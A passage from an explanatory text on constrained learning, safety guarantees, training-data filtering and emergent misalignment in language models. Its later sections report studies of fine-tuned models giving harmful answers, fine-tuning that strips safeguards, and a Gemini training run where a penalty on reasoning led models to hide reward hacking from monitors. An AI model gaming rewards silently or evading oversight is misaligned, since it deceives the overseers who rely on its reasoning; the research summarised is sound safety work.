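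The Seldonian models had a slightly higher squared error than the standard ones. The strong penalty alone achieved nearly the same gap, but the builder would have had to find the right strength, and a penalty ten times weaker had almost no effect.

The Seldonian algorithms returned a model in all 43,303 runs. Each run trained on every student except one and then predicted that student's grade, so any two runs used almost identical data. The runs are therefore weak evidence about how often the algorithms would return a model, or break the limit, with a new sample of students.

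Thomas and colleagues provide better evidence in a second experiment. They trained classifiers to predict whether a student's average would exceed 3.0, under five fairness definitions, and repeated this 250 times with different amounts of data. Only the Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian algorithms reliably met all five definitions. Two other fairness methods, one of them Fairlearn's implementation of the reductions method of Agarwal and colleagues, each violated at least one. Both always returned a classifier, while the Seldonian algorithms often returned none when data were scarce.

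### What the theory of constrained learning adds

A held-out test can reject a model, but a rejection does not reveal whether better training would have produced an acceptable one. Chamon and Ribeiro (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, studied when training can be expected to succeed. They consider problems of the form

$$\min_{f}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell_0(f(x),y)\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[\ell_i(f(x),y)\big] \le c_i, \quad i = 1,\dots,m$$

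where $\ell_0$ is the main loss, each $\ell_i$ measures something the builder wants to limit, and $c_i$ is the limit. Each average can be over a different population, such as women only. The theory also covers constraints that must hold for nearly every individual case.

They call a family of functions learnable under constraints if, with enough examples, a training procedure can achieve two things with probability at least $1-\delta$. The model's main loss must be within $\epsilon$ of the lowest that the constraints allow, and the model must exceed each limit by at most $\epsilon$. Their first theorem states that, for bounded losses, a family is learnable under constraints exactly when it is learnable without them. The number of examples needed from each population is

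$$N \ge C\,\frac{d+\ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}$$

where $d$ is the family's VC dimension and $C$ is a constant. This is the same rate as for ordinary learning. The theorem doesn't give the value of $C$, so a builder cannot use it to calculate how much data to collect.

The result assumes that the builder can find the best model that meets the constraints on the training data. For a neural network, even finding one that meets them can be hard. Chamon and Ribeiro therefore analyze a method that alternates between training the model and raising the penalties for violated constraints, much like the game used for fairness. Their second theorem covers this method under stronger assumptions:

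- The losses are bounded and convex in the model's predictions, and do not change too abruptly.
- The network can imitate every function in a broader, convex family to within a distance $\nu$.
- Some setting of the network meets all the constraints with room to spare.

The main loss may then exceed the best possible value by an extra amount

$$\epsilon_0 = \big(1+\|\mu\|_1+\|\lambda\|_1\big)\,M\nu$$

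Here $M$ bounds how fast the losses change, and $\mu$ and $\lambda$ are the penalties for the average and the case-by-case constraints. Stricter requirements have larger penalties and increase this error. Using a network that can approximate the broader family more closely reduces the error, but adding more data does not.

Chamon and Ribeiro trained a neural network to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. Without a constraint, the network changed its prediction for about 8% of the test cases when they reversed the person's recorded gender. With a constraint on such changes, the prediction stayed the same in over 99% of cases. As they acknowledge, deleting the gender column would have guaranteed this in every case. But the same method can also limit errors on deliberately distorted images, which have no such column to delete.

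*AL-COLE* (Boero, Hounie and Ribeiro, 2025) removed the extra error $\epsilon_0$ by adding a squared term to the penalties. Its theorem doesn't require convexity, but it assumes smooth losses and a solution that satisfies technical conditions that are hard to check for a real network. On the COMPAS data, the method reduced the share of predictions that changed with the defendant's recorded gender from 7.6% to 1.5%.

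Rahimi, Pougkakiotis and Kalogerias (2026), in *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes*, prove that no fixed number of examples is enough for every population when learning with the very flexible family of models they study. They argue that earlier guarantees also depend on the population, because how much room the constraints leave depends on it. They also point out that without convexity, several models may be optimal under the final penalties, and the guarantee is only that an average of their constraint values is acceptable. The reductions method returns a random mixture of classifiers for the same reason.

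A builder therefore usually cannot calculate in advance whether a dataset is large enough for constrained training to work. The held-out test doesn't require that calculation, because it estimates how much one finished model violates the constraint, however the builder trained it.

### Models with equal scores that behave differently

Testing a model on one quantity does not establish how it behaves in other respects. Thomas and colleagues state that their framework does not address behavior the user never considered. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that score equally well on held-out data. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, they showed how much such models can differ in behavior the test does not measure.

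They trained 50 image classifiers with the same data, design and settings, changing only the random seed, which determines arbitrary details such as the network's starting weights. They then tested the networks on ordinary photographs and on severely distorted versions:

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
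| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |

The networks' accuracy varied 24 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A network's accuracy on ordinary images also poorly predicted its accuracy on distorted ones, so choosing the network that did best on the usual test would not reliably give the most robust one.

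The same thing happened with ten models that detect eye disease in photographs of the retina. Two of them had nearly identical calibration on the four camera types in the training data, but differed clearly on a fifth. A hospital with the fifth type of camera could not have known from the standard test which model to use.

For language, D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT five times with different seeds and fine-tuned each version 20 times per task. On a test of resolving pronouns, all 100 models had an accuracy between 96.0% and 96.5%. The models tended to link pronouns to occupations by gender, but the correlation between this tendency and the actual share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 across models. Both the pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed affected the results, so a company that fine-tunes someone else's model inherits some of these differences.

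Models with weak gender associations were about as accurate as models with strong ones, whereas a model trained on the pneumonia data had to treat asthma as a sign of low risk to get the best possible test score. A builder could therefore constrain the gender association and might lose little accuracy, but would first have to think of adding that constraint.

### Certifying only the cases a model handles

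A model that cannot meet a requirement on every case may still meet it on the cases where it is confident. A selective predictor acts when its confidence score is above a threshold and otherwise abstains, for example by passing the case to a person. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, studied how much data it takes to certify such a system. Suppose the requirement is that at most 10% of the cases it handles are wrong, and the builder wants 95% confidence. If the system makes $E$ errors on $n$ held-out cases, it passes when

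$$\Pr\big(\text{Binomial}(n,\,0.1) \le E\big) \le 0.05$$

A system with an error rate of exactly 10% would have at most a 5% chance of doing this well. If the system makes no errors, the builder needs 29 cases, since $0.9^{29}$ is just under 0.05. If the builder wants separate certificates for 50 groups of cases, the 5% has to be split among the groups, and each group needs at least 66 cases.

Real systems make errors, so they need more. Priye and colleagues calculated how many handled cases each group needs for an 80% chance of getting a certificate:

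| Number of groups | True error rate | Cases needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 179 |
| 50 | 5% | 450 |
| 50 | 9% | 13,407 |

Testing 50 groups instead of one multiplies the required sample size by 2.5, and a true error rate close to the limit multiplies it by about another 30. A system can therefore satisfy the constraint in every group and still fail to get certificates.

One of their tests used a language model, Qwen2.5-14B, to choose and fill in single calls to software tools. About 83% of its calls were correct. With a required accuracy of 80%, the procedure certified the model to handle 79% of calls on average. With a required accuracy of 90%, that share fell to 17%. The test didn't include longer tasks, where one wrong call can affect the next.

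The certificates also depend on new cases resembling the certification data. Priye and colleagues tested what happens when they don't, using models that sort users' requests by topic. In one test, they left the requests unchanged but turned a small share of the confident, correct answers into errors, as might happen if a company changed which department handles a request. Software that monitors only the incoming requests cannot detect such a change.

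The monitor also checked answers for 5% of the traffic against the correct ones. When the change affected 2.5% of answers, the monitor detected it within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time. If 2,000 probes means 2,000 requests, the monitor would have checked about 100 answers, and the change would have added only two or three errors among them.

Recertifying the system on new labels helped after a 5% change. It was then right on 91% of the cases it handled, but it handled only about half of all cases. After a 10% change, it could not be certified even with new labels.

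### The same test for fine-tuning from human feedback

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) applied the Seldonian procedure to language models. They fine-tuned three small models with openly available weights and roughly 1.5 to 3 billion parameters: Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2-3B.

Their training data contained pairs of responses, each labeled with which response was more helpful and which was more harmful. They trained a reward model on the helpfulness labels and a cost model on the harmfulness labels. The cost model gives each response a score $C$, and a higher score means more harm.

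They chose a candidate by training the language model to earn high rewards while keeping a pessimistic estimate of its average cost below a limit $\tau$. The estimate was the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation. Like the wide margin in the grade experiment, the added term makes the candidate more likely to pass the test.

For the test, the candidate answers $m$ held-out prompts and the cost model scores its answers. With $\bar C$ for the average score and $s$ for the standard deviation, the method returns the candidate only if

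$$\bar C + \frac{s}{\sqrt m}\,t_{1-\delta,\,m-1} \;\le\; \tau$$

where $t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}$ comes from Student's t-distribution. In one experiment they held out 4,000 prompts for the test. With a standard deviation of 5 and $\delta$ = 0.1, the margin would be about 0.1, so a candidate with an average cost of −0.2 would pass a limit of zero.

Chittepu and colleagues prove that the probability of returning a model whose true average cost exceeds the limit is at most $\delta$. The proof assumes that the average score follows a normal distribution, so the method is quasi-Seldonian in the earlier terminology.

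They checked the failure rate with 30 training runs of the smallest model, using samples of 1,000 prompts and $\delta$ = 0.1. Every candidate passed the test, and none exceeded the limit on a large held-out dataset. With no failures in 30 independent runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 9.5%, just below the promised 10%. Because no candidate exceeded the limit, the experiment doesn't show whether the test would reject a model that does.

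In a single run at each of five limits with Llama 3.2-3B, the new method met all five. Safe RLHF, an earlier method without a final test, failed the two strictest. GPT-4 rated the new method's answer less harmful than Safe RLHF's on 46 of 100 new prompts, more harmful on 29 and equally harmful on 25.

### What the bound covers

The guarantee covers the cost model's average score for the language model's responses to prompts like those in the held-out data. People supplied the preferences used to train the cost model, but the test measured harm only by the cost model's scores. If the cost model gives low scores to a kind of harmful response missing from its training pairs, the language model can pass the test while producing such responses, no matter how many prompts the builder tests.

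The limit is also hard to interpret. The cost model learns only from differences between two responses to the same prompt, so adding 5 to all its scores would leave its training loss unchanged. But the same language model could pass a limit of zero before the addition and fail it afterward. Safe RLHF added terms to the loss that push harmful responses above zero and harmless ones below it. Chittepu and colleagues left these terms out, so nothing in their loss makes zero the boundary between harmless and harmful. A builder would have to set that boundary by having people label individual responses.

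An average can also hide rare but serious harm. If 99% of responses score −5 and 1% score +50, the average is −4.45, which is below zero. The builder could instead bound the share of responses that people judge harmful. If people checked 4,000 responses and found none harmful, the builder could say with 90% confidence that the true share is below about 0.06%. A rate just under that bound would still produce nearly 600 harmful responses in a million similar conversations.

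The guarantee covers one finished model, so a new training run needs its own test, even if only the random seed has changed. It also assumes the mix of prompts stays the same after release. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that users may rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection, and that requests rare in the training data may become common. Unlike a loan applicant, who has one file, a user who wants a harmful answer can try hundreds of wordings and keep the one that works. The average over ordinary prompts puts no useful limit on how often such a user succeeds.

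## Data filtering and narrow fine-tuning in general-purpose models

Developers can try to keep dangerous knowledge from users by leaving it out of the training text, since rewording a request cannot get facts out of a model that never learned them. In classical learning, choosing the data was a dependable means of control. A lender that trained a model only on personal loans could be sure that the data affected only the predicted chance of default. A language model's training data can affect anything it writes, including answers on subjects the data never mention.

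### Filtering biology out of the training text

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that filtering works. It describes an attempt to produce models without knowledge related to biological weapons. The filter first checks documents for terms on a blocklist, such as "pathogen". A language model compiled the blocklist from 24,453 documents on the subject. About 92% of the training documents pass this check and stay in. The rest go to a small text classifier, trained on 198,184 labeled documents, which estimates the probability that a document covers the unwanted material. The filter removes documents whose probability exceeds a threshold.

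The second stage is a classical classifier, so its builders face the same choice as the clinic, between missing documents that may teach the model something dangerous and discarding harmless biology. O'Brien and colleagues preferred to risk false alarms. In the main part of pretraining, they removed everything the blocklist caught, which was 8.4% of documents. For the last part, which used more carefully chosen text, they compared filtering with and without the classifier. The blocklist alone removed 9.4% of documents, but the classifier cleared nearly half of these, which reduced the share removed to 5.0%. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

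They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without the filter. They measured the effect with a public set of multiple-choice questions on topics such as virus genetics. The answers are harmless, but the score is a proxy for dangerous knowledge because people who know the answers are more likely to know dangerous things too.

Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the questions, against 25% for random guessing, so the researchers dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model rated each answer without being shown the others. On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On multiple choice, they scored below the unfiltered model but not as low as models treated with circuit breaking, a kind of further training that scrambles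 a finished model's internal response to harmful text. The filtered models did not do noticeably worse on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

### Resistance to further training

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can train it further, and earlier safeguards usually failed within a few hundred steps of such training. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. Filtering withstood this training more than ten times as long as other safeguards did.

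Circuit breaking soon stopped working even when the researchers trained the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles, while the filtered models' scores did not change. A likely reason is that training a finished model to withhold knowledge leaves most of it in the weights, where a little more training can recover it. A filtered model has to learn the subject from the beginning.

The 10,000-step attack was small in absolute terms, taking about 17 hours on two processors and using about 0.06% as much text as pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They think good training text may be harder to get than computing time, since the questions and documents they used reportedly cost more than $200,000 to make.

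### What the filter does not prevent

The filtered models could still use dangerous information in the prompt. They did well on questions when given the abstract of a research paper that contained the answer. Circuit breaking made models worse at this, so it complements filtering. But no combination withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied the text.

Deleting a column from a loan table is more final than filtering a language model's training data, because a loan officer who knows the missing value has nowhere to enter it. A language model accepts any text, so a user or a search tool can supply the information that was filtered out. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can already find the right paper gains less from the model's help.

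The models in the experiment were also weak. The researchers trained the unfiltered model only until it passed 50% on the standard biology test, and they did not teach any of the models to follow instructions. The questions measure factual knowledge, which is only part of what a person would need to do harm. A cleverer attack might have succeeded, and removing so many documents may have had effects that the usual tests miss.

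The team also tried adding false biology to the training text, hoping that learned falsehoods would be harder to correct than gaps in knowledge. This didn't clearly improve on filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that text resembling biology helped the models guess the answers.

O'Brien and colleagues also doubt that filtering works equally well for everything. Two other teams had removed toxic and harmful text from their pretraining data, and some of their models became easier to manipulate. O'Brien's team suggests that filtering suits precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents. A propensity, such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests, doesn't depend on any particular fact, so there may be no small set of documents to remove.

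### Why filtering did less for Moonshot's model

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with openly available weights, and said it had removed hacking material from the training data. The filtering lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33%, so filtering undid only about a sixth of the improvement between the two models.

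Moonshot AI filtered at a different stage from O'Brien and colleagues, who filtered the text in their biology experiment before their models had learned anything. Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as a version of K3 with much more training after pretraining, largely reinforcement learning across hundreds of domains. If Moonshot filtered only this later training, the filtering left in place whatever K3 had learned about hacking from its pretraining text.

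How well filtering works also depends on the subject. Little text outside biology would teach a model which mutations appeared in an experiment with a flu virus. Breaking into a computer system takes some special knowledge, but it also takes programming, debugging and patience with long tasks. Moonshot was deliberately training the model to program better, so much of the rise from 33% to 81% probably came from data that nobody would label as hacking. The lender had a similar problem when it deleted the group column, because the part of town took over much of that column's effect.

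The tests also measured different things. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot tested whether the model could write working exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a security flaw. The biology test measured knowledge of facts. K3 also has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many as the filtered biology models, and a larger model may be better at inferring what its training text left out. We cannot tell from the two results which of these differences mattered most.

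The reduction could still be useful, since the model's failure rate on the test doubled from 9.5% to 19%. But a developer who filters out a subject cannot assume the model will lack the corresponding skill, so they have to test for it.

### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

Filtering removes data, while fine-tuning adds a small, chosen dataset. Fine-tuning can change behavior that the dataset does not cover, which a builder might not expect. Betley and colleagues (2025) found this when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the requests had not asked for.

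The fine-tuned model also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick cash, and argued for eradicating humanity (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*). Betley and colleagues called this effect emergent misalignment.

Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, a threshold that excluded gibberish. Misaligned answers made up 20% of responses to eight selected questions and 6% of responses to a wider set of 48 questions, which the researchers had fixed in advance.

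As a control, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the same flawed code but presented it as material for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared, so the flawed code alone could not explain the effect. The surrounding text also mattered because it implied a reason for writing the code.

Suppose someone corrupts 6,000 labels in a lender's table, marking borrowers who defaulted as having repaid. The loan model will approve people it should refuse, which could cost the lender a lot of money, but only its predictions of default will be affected. A held-out test with correct labels would detect the damage. A held-out test of the language model on its training task, however, would only have confirmed that it had learned to write insecure code.

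### Evidence about the author

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, contrasts two families of explanation. In the first, the new training examples serve as evidence about who is writing. A pretrained model has learned to continue text by many kinds of authors, and the kind of author affects the answer to every question. If the examples seem to be written by a malicious author, the model will write more like one on all subjects.

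The security-course control fits this account, as Bayes' rule shows. Suppose a model starts with a 1% probability that it is writing as a malicious author, and that malicious authors write flawed code 50 times as often as careful ones. One flawed example multiplies the odds of 1 to 99 by 50, which raises the probability to 34%. A second example raises it to 96%. In a security course, careful authors write flawed code as often as malicious ones, so the examples provide no evidence about the author and the probability stays at 1%. Training a network could have a similar effect, although it does not literally follow this arithmetic.

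In the second group of explanations, the breadth is a by-product of training. Fine-tuning changes weights to reduce the loss on the narrow task. Some of those weights also affect unrelated answers, so those answers change too.

### Blocking a persona subspace

If the first account is right, the model should already represent the kind of author before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf looked for this representation in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open-weight model. Nadaf ran the model on the same response twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as carefully cautious. Because the response was identical, the difference in the model's activations had to come from the description of the speaker.

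Nadaf did this in four domains, including code and sports, and in each extracted four main directions of difference from a space of 5,120 dimensions. The directions from different domains had an average overlap of 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.0008 for random directions. Together, the extracted directions define what Nadaf calls a persona subspace.

To block the subspace, Nadaf removed it from the activations at every step of fine-tuning. If the columns of a matrix $U$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace, the operation replaces an activation $h$ with

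$$h' = h - UU^{\top}h$$

The model then had to learn from the bad advice without using those directions. The table gives the share of answers to unrelated questions that a judge model rated as misaligned:

| Treatment | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on bad advice | 27.7% |
| The same, with the persona subspace blocked | 0.0% |
| The same, with a random subspace blocked | 27.5% |
| No fine-tuning, with the persona subspace added strongly | 45.4% |

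Adding a random direction to the untouched model caused no misalignment. The timing of the blocking also mattered. When Nadaf fine-tuned the model normally and blocked the subspace only while the model was answering, misalignment fell by about a third.

This is good evidence that the model already contained something that broad misalignment depends on. The result is less useful as a remedy because the blocked model did not learn the bad advice either. Its score on the trained behavior fell from 0.90 to zero. Nadaf cautions that this score uses the same alignment ratings as the main result, so the two are not independent. The experiment does not show whether blocking the subspace removed a disposition toward harm or left the model unable to portray any bad character.

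It also concerns a single model, which did not show the contrast originally found with code. Between 1.8% and 5.2% of the model's answers were misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code, and between 4.5% and 8.0% after fine-tuning on the security-course version.

Nadaf did find a faint difference at the very first training step. A small step of size $\eta$ on an example $z$ changes the log-probability of some other answer $a$ by approximately

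$$\eta\;\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(a)\cdot\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(z)$$

for plain gradient training. If the two gradients point in similar directions, learning the example also makes the answer more likely. Nadaf used a version of this for the optimizer in the experiment. For 69% of the groups of test questions, the first step on insecure code pushed further toward a misaligned answer than the first step on the security-course version did. But the difference was only about 7% of the push they had in common, and on a comparable scale ordinary chat data pushed harder than insecure code. That common push looks more like the by-product account, so the two explanations may each be partly right.

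Related interventions can backfire. Nadaf cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt (2026) on a smaller model, in which steering the activations away from the persona direction during training, instead of removing the direction, raised misalignment from 24% to 51%. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that training compensated for the steering. The experiment had only one run per condition, but it suggests that even after finding the right direction, developers need to test what each operation on it does.

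### Training settings

Other researchers look for the cause in the fine-tuning process. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, compared misalignment with how well each model had learned its narrow dataset. In most cases, models with lower training loss gave more misaligned answers to unrelated questions. A study may therefore find one dataset more harmful than another because its learning rate or number of training steps made the model learn that dataset more thoroughly.

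They also tested whether a different training path could teach the narrow task without the broad effect. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, using several learning-rate schedules. No run was much better aligned than another unless it had learned the advice less well, so changing the schedule was not a useful means of control in this experiment.

Another of their tests used human-written answers from a chemistry forum. Fine-tuning on the most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, and so did fine-tuning on the most upvoted ones, to a lesser degree. The persona account does not easily explain the second result, since highly rated answers are poor evidence of a malicious author. Fine-tuning may also weaken earlier safety training, whatever the new data contain. As some support for this, the fine-tuned models tended to do worse on the questions where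 the original pretrained model had done worse, although the correlation was only about 0.3.

Overfitting in a loan model shows up in its error rate on held-out loans. Fine-tuning a general-purpose model on financial questions may also change its answers about history or personal problems, but a held-out set of financial questions would not show those changes.

### What a misalignment rate measures

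The same model had a rate of 20% on eight questions and 6% on 48, so a single rate is hard to interpret without knowing which questions were used. Domingues and colleagues also cite work in which rescoring the same answers with a different judge or threshold changed the rate substantially. Nadaf noticed that the judge mostly used about ten different scores, so the number of answers below 30 depended heavily on how often it gave one particular score.

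A high rate can also have other causes. A model trained on bad medical advice has only learned its task when it gives such advice, and a model that has become less capable may give harmful answers by mistake. Domingues and colleagues built a benchmark, EMERGE, to exclude both causes. It has 3,202 test items covering eight behaviors, including deception, discrimination and flattery. For each fine-tuned model, it leaves out the items that match the subject of the training data, so a model trained on insecure code gets no requests for malware. It also compares each model with its earlier version and measures general ability separately.

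For 12 of their 13 harmful datasets, the researchers also trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers. The control models showed almost no broad misalignment, which is evidence that the harmful answers caused the effect. This differs from the chemistry result, where even training on upvoted answers did some damage. Forum answers may not be as harmless as the control answers, and the two teams used different models, questions and judges.

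Across eight models, Domingues and colleagues found that fine-tuned models that misbehaved at nearly the same overall rate could do so in very different ways. In earlier work they cite, models trained on insecure code tended to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on incorrect advice made directly harmful recommendations. Domingues and colleagues did only one training run for each combination of model and dataset, so some of the differences they found could be due to chance.

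Fairness statistics had a similar problem, where one measure missed differences that another showed. But a loan model makes only two kinds of error, and a lender can count both, whereas a language model can go wrong in more ways than any list of behaviors covers.

### Training examples that look harmless

A filter like the one for biology judges documents by their content. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) address a harder case, in which fine-tuning weakens a model's safety training even though no example looks harmful. They cite an experiment by He and colleagues (2024), who chose 100 harmless examples whose gradients resembled those of harmful ones. Attempts to get around the model's safeguards succeeded more than 70% of the time after fine-tuning on these examples, compared with 13% after fine-tuning on 100 random ones. Many of the chosen examples were lists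 or math questions.

Reddy and colleagues score each training example by how closely its gradient matches the gradients of unsafe answers. They first tested this on emergent misalignment, using 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 of secure code. For one model, a randomly chosen insecure example scored higher than a randomly chosen secure one 86.5% of the time. For another, it did so 60.4% of the time, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

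They then scored all 939,343 examples in the fine-tuning data for Tulu 3, which took about an hour on eight processors, and removed the fifth that best matched unsafe answers. The removed examples included failed attempts to use software tools and arithmetic problems told as stories. When models were trained on the remaining data, the success rate of attacks fell by up to 22%, and the models mostly kept their abilities. Asking a language model to pick out the unsafe examples worked less well.

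An expert may spot leakage in a loan table by reading its column names, but reading these fine-tuning examples would not have revealed the problem, which was how training on them changed the model. The method needs a collection of unsafe answers for comparison, so it may miss kinds of harm that the collection lacks.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Developers who cannot find the data responsible for an unwanted behavior can try to penalize the behavior directly, but this can also have side effects. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of problems such as reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward through a shortcut. For example, a model might make a program pass its tests without solving the problem.

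Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026) described a small experimental training run in which a penalty for reward hacking also applied to the written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main figures. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A developer who looked only at the reasoning might therefore have concluded that the penalty was working.

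If the number of hacks rose as much as the signs of them, then for every 100 hacks at the start of training the figures would be:

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

On this estimate, silent hacks quadrupled while openly mentioned ones fell by only about a tenth. The 61% drop would then mostly reflect less discussion of hacking rather than a decline in hacking itself.

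To illustrate the incentive, suppose that an honest attempt earns 0.4 points on average, a shortcut earns 0.9, and reasoning that mentions a shortcut loses 0.6 points. An openly discussed shortcut then earns 0.3, less than honest work, but a silent one still earns 0.9, so training favors the silent shortcut. Without the penalty, both kinds of shortcut earn 0.9, and training has no preference for silence. In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

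This was a single small run, and Google did not use it for any released model. It fits a pattern that *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* tries to predict, in which a penalty conflicts with the reasoning a task requires. In one of the paper's examples, a model must track a series of coin flips while a penalty discourages long reasoning, and it starts to use abbreviations that a reader can't interpret with confidence. Google avoids penalizing what its models write in their reasoning, and Dragan and Popa (2026) give the run as an example of why in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*.

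A penalty in a loan model's loss can also have unwelcome effects, as when a fairness penalty led the model to use the part of town as a proxy. But the penalty can change only the predicted probabilities, and the lender can check all of them against the outcomes of held-out loans. The loan model doesn't write explanations that training could change without changing its decisions.
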